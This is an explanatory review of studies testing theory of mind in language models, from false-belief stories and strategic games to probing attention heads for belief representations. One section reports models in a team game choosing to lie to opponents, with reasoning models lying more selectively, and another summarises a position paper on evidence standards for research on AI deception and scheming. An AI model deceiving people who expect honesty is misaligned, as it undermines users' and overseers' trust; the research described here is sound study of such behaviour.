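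Counting a set only when every answer in it is right is a strict standard. A model that gets 95% of single answers right, and makes its mistakes independently, completes only 66% of eight-question sets. Trott and colleagues compared models with 613 people who each read one passage, and only about 82.7% of the people answered correctly. By the same calculation, a person would get eight such questions all right only 22% of the time. A tester who assumes that people would score 100% will underrate the model by comparison, so Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance wherever possible.

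A tester who can read the model's probabilities has a finer measure. Trott and colleagues stopped each passage just before the last word and compared the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = ln P(first place) − ln P(second place)

A positive value means the model gives the object's original location a higher probability than its new one. Suppose that when Ines misses the move, a model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.60 and "cabinet" 0.20, so the log odds are 1.10. When she watches the move, it gives them 0.45 and 0.35, and the log odds are 0.25. "Drawer" is more probable both times, so the model gets the control wrong. But the log odds fell, so its prediction depends to some extent on what Ines saw. Trott and colleagues call this sensitivity and report it separately from accuracy.

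### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The debate over whether language models pass such tests grew quickly in 2023 after a study by Michal Kosinski. The models he tested are long out of date, but the objections to his study apply equally to later ones. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for the study, to keep the models from relying on memory. In some, an object moves while a character is away, and in others a container has a misleading label. Kosinski gave the tasks to 11 models, and GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the same share as six-year-olds in earlier research.

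Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic tasks don't measure it in people either. Hu and colleagues reject this choice, using the mirror test as an analogy. In that test, a child with a red dot on her forehead sees her reflection and touches her own forehead. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes without recognising itself, but the test may still be a good one for children.

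In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small details of Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted this. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate.

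In effect, Ullman had written new true-belief controls. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats what appears to be Kosinski's reply, that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief stories that one GPT-3 model failed. Eight stories are too few to estimate how often a model will go wrong, but they are enough to cast doubt on its earlier successes, because a model that always expects Sam to believe the label, whatever she can see, will also get the original story right.

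Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated the transparent-container failures by changing the stories one step at a time. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. When the story stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. Keller and Eisenmann take this as a sign that the models lacked knowledge of the physical world, rather than the ability to represent beliefs. This defence works only in part, because the inference requires more than knowing that light passes through clear plastic. It also requires knowing that people form beliefs from what they see, which is a large part of theory of mind, and a model that lacks this knowledge will often get beliefs wrong. In a later experiment, people also did worse on altered stories like these, but the models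 still did significantly worse than people.

In 2024 Shapira and colleagues published a broader set of stress tests in *Clever Hans or neural theory of mind?* Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. The models they tested failed on altered versions of many tasks, which suggested that shallow heuristics could explain their successes on the originals. In one altered story, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". An engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label, which she then reads.

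The engineer knows what is on the drive, but Hu and colleagues point out that a story can mislead readers just by mentioning a detail. People watching a scene choose what to notice, whereas readers assume that the writer had a reason for including each detail. So if a story ends with the engineer reading the label, readers have reason to think the label matters. Some errors on altered stories may therefore come from a reasonable reading of an oddly written text. Testers can check this by giving the same text to people.

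### Comparing models and people on other tests

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 1,907 human participants on tests that ranged from false beliefs to irony. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, the false-belief test could not show much difference between people and models because both got nearly everything right.

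The results on faux pas are more instructive, because the original test alone would have overrated LLaMA2 and underrated GPT-4. Somebody commits a faux pas by saying something hurtful without realising it, for example by criticising the curtains to the friend who has just chosen them. To recognise one, the test-taker has to see that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4 did badly at this, but it was the only test on which LLaMA2 did better than people. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory. It may simply have been biased towards answering that people don't know things, which is correct whenever there really is a faux pas. GPT-4 seemed able to make the inference but was too cautious to state a conclusion.

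Strachan and colleagues drew on established tests, so critics suspected that the models had seen them in training. *ToMBench* (2024) uses newly written items instead. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% on them, compared with 86.1% for people, but it did better than people on the false-belief items. The paper suggests this is because those items often follow the same pattern, in which one person moves an object without another knowing. If so, false-belief stories make language models look better at theory of mind than other tests do.

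Street and colleagues tested models on higher orders of belief, such as what Ann believes that Ben believes that Cara believes. The models reached adult human level, and GPT-4 did better than people on sixth-order questions. In other studies, accuracy fell as the order rose, or models passed the standard second-order Sally-Anne task but not always a reworded version. GPT-4's lead on sixth-order questions may also come from better access to the text rather than a better understanding of minds. People probably fail these questions mainly because they lose track of who thinks what, while a model has the whole text available when it answers.

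### Results from 2026

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that the GPT models dominate this research. Their developer does not disclose what they were trained on. Trott and colleagues instead tested 41 models from five families, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. They wanted to know how much of human performance on false-belief stories a system could acquire from the statistics of language alone.

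In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object move. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, against 50% for guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. One of them had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from each model's log odds. Adding whether the character saw the move improved the prediction considerably for all 41 models, which suggests that none of them had picked up everything people rely on in these stories. By contrast, the size of the effect of the word "thinks" in people fell in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics can in principle account for this effect of wording, but do not currently account for how strongly people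 respond to what the character knows.

In Trott and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and the best models were only 8.2 points behind people. The study left out the strongest commercial models, which Trott and colleagues accept would probably do better. It is therefore good evidence that text alone can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, but only weak evidence of an upper limit on that sensitivity.

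Language models show a different weakness when beliefs change. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) had language models play two characters in a conversation, each with thoughts hidden from the other. At a planned point, one character's belief changes. In one conversation, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, and then learns from the manager that it needs 24 hours' notice. Nguyen and colleagues asked six models 5,794 four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows some of the average scores.

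| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% |
| What does the character believe now? | 63.9% |
| What does one character think the other believes? | 47.2% |
| What does a character wrongly believe? | 44.7% |
| What did the character believe before the change? | 27.7% |

Guessing would give 25%, so on average the models could hardly identify what Alex had believed a few lines earlier. The smallest models did worse. LLaMA 3.1 8B got 12.1% right, and a model can score that far below chance only if something draws it to a wrong answer. The draw is probably the new belief, which was one of the options in the restaurant example. The best of the six models, LLaMA 3.3 70B, got only 40.9%.

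Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a memory problem, similar to people's tendency to overweight recent information. If they are right, the models should have the same trouble recalling earlier facts. A control could test this by asking what the restaurant's rule was before the manager changed it, without mentioning anyone's beliefs. The study has no such control and no human comparison, and language models both wrote the conversations and checked the questions. All six models were well behind the best available in 2026. Still, an assistant that forgets what its user used to think will have trouble explaining her earlier decisions, and ordinary false-belief stories would not reveal the problem.

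Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, replaced stories with games that reward predicting an opponent. In the first game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. People averaged 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model scored much lower (0.371 and 0.359) because they shirked almost every time.

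These two models improved greatly, to 0.556 and 0.502, when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent. That explanation fits GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. But DeepSeek and a Gemini model also earned more with the new prompt, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and the Gemini model's were significantly worse. At least part of the gain must have another cause, perhaps just that the prompt stopped the models from shirking all the time.

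The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs with different depths of mentalising, meaning how many levels of "I think that you think" their model of the player contained. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and it did better as the opponent's reasoning became deeper, while people did slightly worse. According to a model of strategic reasoning that Sohail and colleagues fitted to the choices, GPT-5 usually reasoned one level deeper than its opponent, which is the correct adaptation. People clearly did this only against the simplest program. However, the analysis left out almost half the rounds because the fitted model did not clearly favour any level, and players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. The 2,099 artificial players were also repeated runs of a few models and behaved much more alike than people, so their results can't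 show how other models would play.

GPT-5 was released in August 2025. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark built around explicit models of characters' beliefs, also reports results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Models released in 2026 may well do better on all of these tests.

### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues expect the answer to whether language models have theory of mind to change with every new model, partly because researchers mean different things by the question. Some ask whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as a person would. Others ask whether the model makes its inference by the same computation as a person. Most of the favourable evidence, such as Kosinski's, concerns the first question, while critics such as Ullman write altered stories because they are interested in the second, so both sides can be right about the same model.

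Hu and colleagues think that tests should try to identify the computation a model performs. Theory of mind supports too many kinds of behaviour to test them all, just as a calculator can't be tested on every multiplication. Knowing the computation would make it possible to predict how the model will do on untested cases. As a step in this direction, they recommend testing the same principle in different situations. In one such test, AGENT, a program might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. It then has to predict what the character will do at a barrier with a hole in it.

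This standard is hard to apply because psychologists do not agree on what people compute. People may use something like inverse planning, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or infer mental states directly from visible cues. Until that is settled, nobody can say whether a model does the same. For someone building or judging a machine, it seems more useful to ask an intermediate question, whether the machine represents beliefs in a way that carries over to new situations. The food-truck model does this by design, even if people turn out to reason differently.

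Harder stories alone will not show whether a language model represents beliefs in this way. As models improve, testers need more complicated stories to make them fail, and these also test other abilities, such as remembering a long text or knowing how materials behave. Hu and colleagues therefore ask testers to state which other abilities a story requires and to add controls for them. They make an exception for products that could harm people. A model that advises users in distress has to get their beliefs right even in complicated situations, and it matters less which ability caused a mistake.

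### How much evidence a human-like description needs

Researchers who study animals have long dealt with similar problems. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) credit him with including control trials but ask for tests of other explanations, such as associative learning. They recommend building a case gradually from different kinds of evidence, an approach that has worked with animals and small children. At the workshop documented by Alon and colleagues, the psychologist Geoff Bird went further and called for abandoning inadequate tests.

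Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, make a related criticism of research on deception, scheming and similar behaviour in AI. They do not discuss false-belief tests, but their three kinds of evidence apply to them well:

- Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something under stated conditions. A score on a set of stories is evidence of this kind.
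- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect that matters, whatever the reason for it. For theory of mind, this could mean that people get better help from a model that passes.
- Causal evidence shows why the behaviour occurs. It requires changing the suspected cause and observing whether the behaviour changes with it.

Gupta and colleagues object to researchers describing behavioural evidence in terms of intentions or inner mechanisms. They also show that behavioural results can depend on how they are scored. When they rescored the same model outputs with different automatic judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. False-belief tests mostly avoid this problem because the correct answer is a single word, but tests with open answers, including many on faux pas and irony, do not.

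Gupta and colleagues also respond to three objections. The first is that demanding strong evidence can be dangerous, since the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. In reply, they argue that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring and outside evaluation. They ask only that researchers not present uncertain findings as settled. This distinction is reasonable but may be hard to maintain in practice, because officials who hear that the evidence is merely behavioural may decide to do nothing.

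Another objection is that words such as "deception" communicate a risk quickly, and that some of these traits may not be specifically human. Any system optimised for something might come to pursue goals, for example. Gupta and colleagues would keep the words but want each study to define them in terms of what it measured. "Theory of mind" would also benefit from such definitions, since it may mean a score on stories in one study and a way of thinking in another.

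Some researchers argue that strict standards discourage the exploratory work that finds interesting behaviour. Gupta and colleagues accept such work as long as its authors label it as exploratory. Kosinski similarly changed the title of his study from *Theory of mind may have spontaneously emerged in large language models* in the first version, in 2023, to *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* in the version published in 2024. The new title stays within what behavioural evidence can support.

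## Testing whether a model acts on the beliefs it attributes

Question-and-answer tests can't show whether a model acts on the beliefs it attributes, because they don't require the model to use its answers. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests therefore measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. Testers can usually assume that a person who makes such a prediction also uses it in her own decisions. Riemer and colleagues see no reason to assume this of a language model, which can explain its behaviour convincingly in ways that have little to do with how it reached its decision.

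They score literal theory of mind by how accurately the model predicts another agent's moves. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward that the model misses by not playing the best policy against this particular partner:

Regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r\*ₜ is the reward that the best policy would have earned.

### Losing to an opponent who always plays rock

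In the simplest experiment by Riemer and colleagues, a language model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the program's move is rock, a player who always answers with paper earns 1 per round. A player who chooses at random earns 0 on average, so her regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, is 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues also asked each model to predict the program's moves, and calculated the regret it would have had by playing the best reply to its own predictions.

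| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |

LLaMA-2 70B predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but played only about as well as random choice. Mixtral showed the same gap between prediction and play in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Putting Mixtral's own prediction into the prompt helped only a little. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret fell from 0.881 to 0.643, while acting on the prediction would have cut it to 0.119.

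A model can also play well while predicting its opponent poorly. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.074 in rock-paper-scissors, slightly better than the learning program, but it predicted just 63.7% of its opponent's moves. Its regret was much higher, at 0.906, when the opponent's moves depended on the model's.

These models are old. Predicting another rock after fifty rocks requires only continuing a pattern, and Riemer and colleagues accept that their definitions do not require an explicit model of anyone's mind. The experiment is good evidence that a model's choices can be inconsistent with its predictions, but it provides little evidence about beliefs.

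Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested the use of beliefs more directly in *SimpleToM*, first published in 2024. Each short story contains a fact that a character cannot know, but doesn't say that she is unaware of it. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The model has to answer whether she knows this, what she will do next, and whether what she did was reasonable. Models usually recognised that the character did not know the fact, but they often failed to predict that she would act accordingly, and they were worst at judging her behaviour. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the mismatch between what models report and how they act a "knowing-doing gap". SimpleToM only tests answers about a character, so a further step is to make the model a participant with something to gain.

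### Tell, ask or pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) built a text game for this purpose. The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as their opponents. The players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Some of them put objects in the containers, move the objects around, or leave the room. A player outside the room can't see what happens inside. At the end, A learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that player answers, A can tell someone what is in a container, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point.

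Suppose B has to answer, and A knows what is in the bag. A's team then scores as follows:

| | A passes | A tells B |
|---|---|---|
| B is right about the bag | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| B is mistaken | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Telling B gains half a point if B is mistaken and loses half a point if B is right. A model that always shares what it knows therefore does no better overall than one that never does. When A is unsure whether B is mistaken, it should tell B only if a mistake is more likely than not.

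Ackerman used four conditions:

- Own knowledge: A has to answer. It should pass if it was in the room to the end, and ask B if it left while others stayed.
- Teammate's knowledge: B has to answer. A should pass if B was in the room to the end, and tell B if somebody changed the contents after B left.
- True or false belief: B has left the room in every scenario, and A should tell B only if B's belief is now wrong.
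- Teammate or opponent: somebody lacks information, and A should help its own team but not the other one.

In each condition, a model that always makes the same choice scores 50%. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, giving each 26 scenarios ten times with different objects and containers. Some models had to answer at once, others could write out their reasoning first, and several were tested both ways.

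Ackerman reports that, without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance in any condition. The most recent models matched people at modeling what others know and believe, but no model scored clearly above chance at modeling its own knowledge. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect in all four conditions.

A model that "matched people" here matched ten participants, recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, who saw each scenario once. Ackerman suspects they were cleverer and more attentive than average, and uses their scores only to show that the scenarios are clear and the tasks possible.

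GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90.0% in the teammate's-knowledge condition without writing anything down. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% in that condition but only 60.0% in the true-or-false condition, where it had to separate true beliefs from false ones. A model could produce this pattern by telling B whenever B is outside the room. That rule is always right in the teammate's-knowledge condition, because B is outside exactly when B is mistaken. In the true-or-false condition B is always outside, so the rule gets half the answers wrong. Ackerman retested seven of the more successful models, and only GPT-5.2-chat did well in both conditions, scoring 98.3% in each. The other six scored between 53% and 63% in the true-or-false condition.

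### Where the failures come from

The retest included two modified versions of the game. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and kept the rules and payoffs the same. In the other, the story stayed the same, but instead of choosing an action, the models had to give a one-word answer to a question about what someone knew or believed. The table gives average scores for models responding without written reasoning. One of the seven models did not keep to one-word answers, so the last column covers six.

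| Condition | Acting on the story | Acting on a list of beliefs | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| True or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | – |

The third row is the clearest example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The models were almost always right when asked what B believed, and almost always made the right choice when B's belief was given to them in a list. But they did little better than chance when they had to work out the belief and act on it in one step. Ackerman concludes that they have trouble tracking beliefs in a form they can use for further reasoning. However, the 99.7% comes only from scenarios in which B was mistaken, so it has no true-belief control.

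Written reasoning seems to help because the model in effect writes the list itself. It helped most by stopping models from telling people things unnecessarily. In one scenario, B watches C put an orange in the bag and then leaves. Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange when it had to answer at once, but when it could reason first, it noted that B had seen the orange go in, and passed.

Ackerman also tried to make the scenarios harder in two ways. Adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect on models that answered at once. Adding changes in what the players knew or believed, while keeping the number of events constant, lowered their scores. For instance, someone might move an object and put it back while B is out, which makes B's belief false and then true again. The lower scores would be expected if the successful models track beliefs, but some of these changes come from moving the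 object, so tracking the object may also have become harder.

### Knowing that one doesn't know

The models' failure in the condition that tested their own knowledge is the most surprising result, because people found that condition no harder than the others. Five of the seven retested models scored 50.0%, which a model would score by passing every time. They apparently did not account for the fact that the contents could have changed after they left.

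However, the payoffs make this condition harder to interpret than Ackerman's scoring suggests. If A asks B, the team is sure of 0.5 points. If A passes, it earns 1 point if the object is still where A last saw it. Passing is therefore the better choice if A thinks the object is more than 50% likely to still be there, and A isn't told how likely that is. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 considered that somebody might have moved a brick, judged that it was probably still in the bag, and passed to save half a point. Ackerman counts this as an error, but the model had recognised that it didn't know where the brick was and made a defensible bet.

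The two changed versions largely answer this objection for models that don't write out their reasoning. When simply asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, with no points at stake, these models were right only 61.5% of the time. When the list included a reminder that things can happen while they are out of the room, six of the seven chose correctly every time under the original payoffs. The objection still applies to the reasoning models, whose mistakes may include some reasonable bets. Ackerman found that these models did better when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" rather than "you", although models that very often used "I" tended to keep insisting that they knew the answer.

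### Lies to opponents

The rules allow lying, and it sometimes helps. Suppose C, on the opposing team, has to answer and knows that the bag holds an apple. C's team will earn a point unless A intervenes. A can give up half a point to tell C that the bag holds something else. If C believes this, C's team doesn't earn the point, and A's team ends up half a point better off relative to its opponents. If C is already mistaken, the lie only wastes half a point.

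Models that wrote out their reasoning lied more often and were much better at limiting their lies to cases where lying could help. GPT-5-chat, for example, passed when it had to answer at once, but when it could reason first, it worked out that C knew about the apple and told C that the bag held a brick. The study's newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman tentatively attributes to character training.

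A model has to use an opponent's beliefs to choose whom to deceive and when, so these choices are some evidence of functional theory of mind. Ackerman cautions that the models may instead be matching patterns from stories about deception. The game also permits lies, so it can't measure how readily a model would deceive someone who expects honesty.

### Choosing the same word

In Ackerman's game, the model needs to know what B believes, but not what B expects of the model. The Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, which Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google (2026) present in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, can require both. Two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. A Schelling point is an option that people choose in such situations because they expect others to choose it too.

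Each copy plays someone with a profession. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". Each player learns whether the other knows their profession. If each knows the other's, "stitches" is the natural choice because it fits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should choose "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows the other's, Rocca and colleagues expect them to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

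The study covered 14 models, most of them open-weight with between 1 and 31 billion parameters. Each model played 90 games, one for each combination of ten scenarios, three states of knowledge and three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games. One prompt asked for an immediate answer, another for step-by-step reasoning, and the third for reasoning about what the other player knew.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Most models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
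|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "stitches" | Best results, but often under half the games | Nearly always right |
| Only the tailor | "scalpel" | About 20–30% | Nearly always right |
| Neither | "bicycle" | About 10–30% with the prompt about the other's knowledge, almost none otherwise | Struggled without that prompt |

Two players who chose at random would both pick the expected word in 1 game out of 16, or about 6%.

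When only one player knew the other's profession, that player caused most of the failures. For example, a tailor who knows the other player is a surgeon has to set tailoring aside and pick the word that comes naturally to a surgeon. The tailor often chose "fabric" or "stitches", and its written reasoning often left out what the surgeon knew or got it wrong. When neither player knew the other's profession, the most common error was to pick the word for one's own profession and assume it was the obvious choice for everyone. When both knew, models more often made odd associations between words or invented rules, such as a requirement to be original. In many failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words.

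The low scores of the small models are fairly convincing, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is less convincing. That model wrote the scenarios, including the words that were supposed to stand out, and classified the errors. Rocca and colleagues have not yet systematically checked its classifications against human judgement. They also have no human scores, so we don't know how often two people would agree on a word such as "bicycle".

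### Sharing a house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts similar problems into a simulated 3D house. Most of its 300 tasks involve three agents that have to open or close furniture and put objects in the right places. Each agent is barred from some rooms, has private information, and can send only a few messages. *EnactToM* measures functional theory of mind by whether the agents get the house into the required state, and literal theory of mind by asking each agent afterwards what the others know.

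A language model generated the tasks from example tasks. Current models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard set and 90% of those used for the hard set. On the hard set, none of the seven models completed any task on all three attempts. The table shows average success per attempt for the four models with complete results. The other three had missing runs, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures.

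| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: reporting | Hard: acting | Hard: reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard set, all four models were much better at reporting what others knew than at acting. Juneja and colleagues emphasise this gap, but it doesn't hold on the standard set, where GPT-5.4 did equally well at both and the two Gemini models were better at acting. The hard tasks were largely derived from tasks that models had failed to carry out, which partly explains the low scores for acting. The higher scores for reporting also suggest that the reporting questions were easier. These results show that agents can know who knows what and still fail at the task, but they can't show how large the gap is in general.

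Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and classed 37 as breakdowns in which agents mishandled what their partners knew or could do. In one task, three agents had to put a picture frame on the right cabinet, and only one of them knew which cabinet that was. It spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling the others. By then a partner had guessed and put the frame on the wrong cabinet. In another task, an agent twice asked its partner to put a bowl down in the kitchen, although the partner was barred from the kitchen.

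It is less certain that a lack of theory of mind caused these failures. The agent that knew about the cabinet may not have realised that its partners needed the information, or it may have realised this and put its own jobs first. Juneja and colleagues asked their questions only at the end, so the answers don't show what the agent thought while it was keeping quiet. Pausing the task to ask the agent whether its partners knew about the cabinet would help distinguish the two explanations.

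### What else can go wrong

A model can choose badly even when it knows what its partner will do. Riemer and colleagues told LLaMA-3 70B what its partner was about to do, so its errors couldn't be due to a poor model of the partner. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.238, almost three times that of the learning program. In the prisoner's dilemma it was 0.839, against 0.086 for the program. Riemer and colleagues attribute the failure to difficulty in reasoning over a long prompt, and removing information sometimes helped. With an added instruction to maximise reward, regret in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.767, and it fell to 0.241 when they also removed the payoff table.

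Ackerman's weakest models seem to have a similar problem. Seven of them answered questions about the teammate's knowledge correctly 86.4% of the time, but chose correctly in that condition only 44.0% of the time, or 51.7% when the beliefs were listed. Two models did worse with the list, apparently because they misread it as an answer key. For these weaker models, at least part of the difficulty is choosing a sensible action once the belief is known. The more capable models improved greatly with the same list, so their difficulty is mainly working out the belief in a usable form.

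Supplying the missing beliefs is therefore a useful control for any game of this kind. Juneja and colleagues used it to select their tasks, keeping only those that agents could complete when everyone had all the private information. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible. The tasks that pass can still be hard for reasons other than missing beliefs, because agents with private information also have to decide how to use their few messages.

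A model can also score low because of how its partner plays, since the best move depends on what the partner will do. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is the safest policy against an opponent who looks for patterns to exploit, but it is a mistake against one who plays rock a hundred times in a row. Some researchers think that AI agents should generally aim for safe policies like random play. Riemer and colleagues agree that this is best when all the players are AI systems, but argue that people often play suboptimally, so a model that adapts to them will do better.

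The partner matters even more in the word game, where a pair fails if either player chooses wrongly. Suppose neither player knows the other's profession, and the tailor guesses from the list that the other player is a surgeon who will pick "scalpel" without thinking. The tailor should then pick "scalpel" too. If the guess is right, the pair wins, but Rocca and colleagues would not count "scalpel" as the expected answer. If the other player reasons well and chooses "bicycle", the pair loses because the tailor underestimated its partner. Rocca and colleagues plan to pair different models with each other, and later with people. Pairing one model with several partners whose habits the tester knows would show whether it adjusts its choice to each partner.

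## Looking for representations of belief inside a model

We can't tell from its behaviour whether the agent that kept quiet about the cabinet represented what its partners knew. Researchers who have a network's parameters can look for the representation directly. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list layer by layer, partly through attention heads, small components that fetch information from earlier tokens. Researchers usually train a probe to read a character's belief from the activations, check that the probe isn't just reading facts or wording, and then change the activations to see whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

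### Reading a belief with a probe

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses short stories about what a character believes. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story followed by a statement about the milk, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Each pair of story and statement has two labels, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether Noor believes it.

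| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

For each head and each label, they trained a separate probe:

P(label is "yes") = σ(w · x + b)

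Here x is the head's activity, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probes could predict the facts from the activity of many heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on stories they had not been trained on.

High accuracy shows that a simple calculation can extract the information from the network, but the probe may have found something other than what its label describes. In the table, a probe can get every fact right by detecting whether the statement names the second milk in the story. Noor's belief is harder to predict with such a shortcut, because it depends on both the statement and what she saw. A probe with two separate signals, one for the milk and one for whether she saw the swap, could get at most three of the four rows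 right, or 75%. Probes on the best heads scored higher, so the network had probably combined the two signals.

It might have combined them using a version of Perner and Ruffman's behaviour rule. A tester could check this by applying the trained probe, unchanged, to stories in which a colleague phones Noor about the swap. Even if the probe still gives the right answer, the model might not use the information.

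### Changing the activity

To find out whether the model uses it, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of the most informative heads while the model answered questions:

new x = x + α · s · d

The direction d comes from a probe, s is the usual spread of activity along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. The table shows how often two models identified the character's belief after the shift. "Both" is the share of stories in which a model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

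| Direction of the shift | Mistral: true / false / both | DeepSeek: true / false / both |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95% / 33% / 31% | 73% / 47% / 37% |
| Random | 97% / 33% / 32% | 72% / 49% / 40% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% / 30% / 29% | 73% / 50% / 42% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% / 49% / 41% | 65% / 46% / 44% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% / 66% / 58% | 63% / 74% / 38% |

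Being able to read a belief from a model's activity does not guarantee that changing that activity will change the model's answers. In the third row, the probe had found a direction for the character's belief, but pushing the activity in that direction changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal for the facts overwhelmed it. Pushing in the direction in the last row, which separates belief from fact, doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs.

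The "both" column matters most, because a shift that only made the model favour the original milk would raise one score and lower the other. Mistral's share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 31% to 58%, which is good evidence that the direction affects how it distinguishes the two cases. DeepSeek's share hardly changed and stayed below the result for a random shift, so DeepSeek mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

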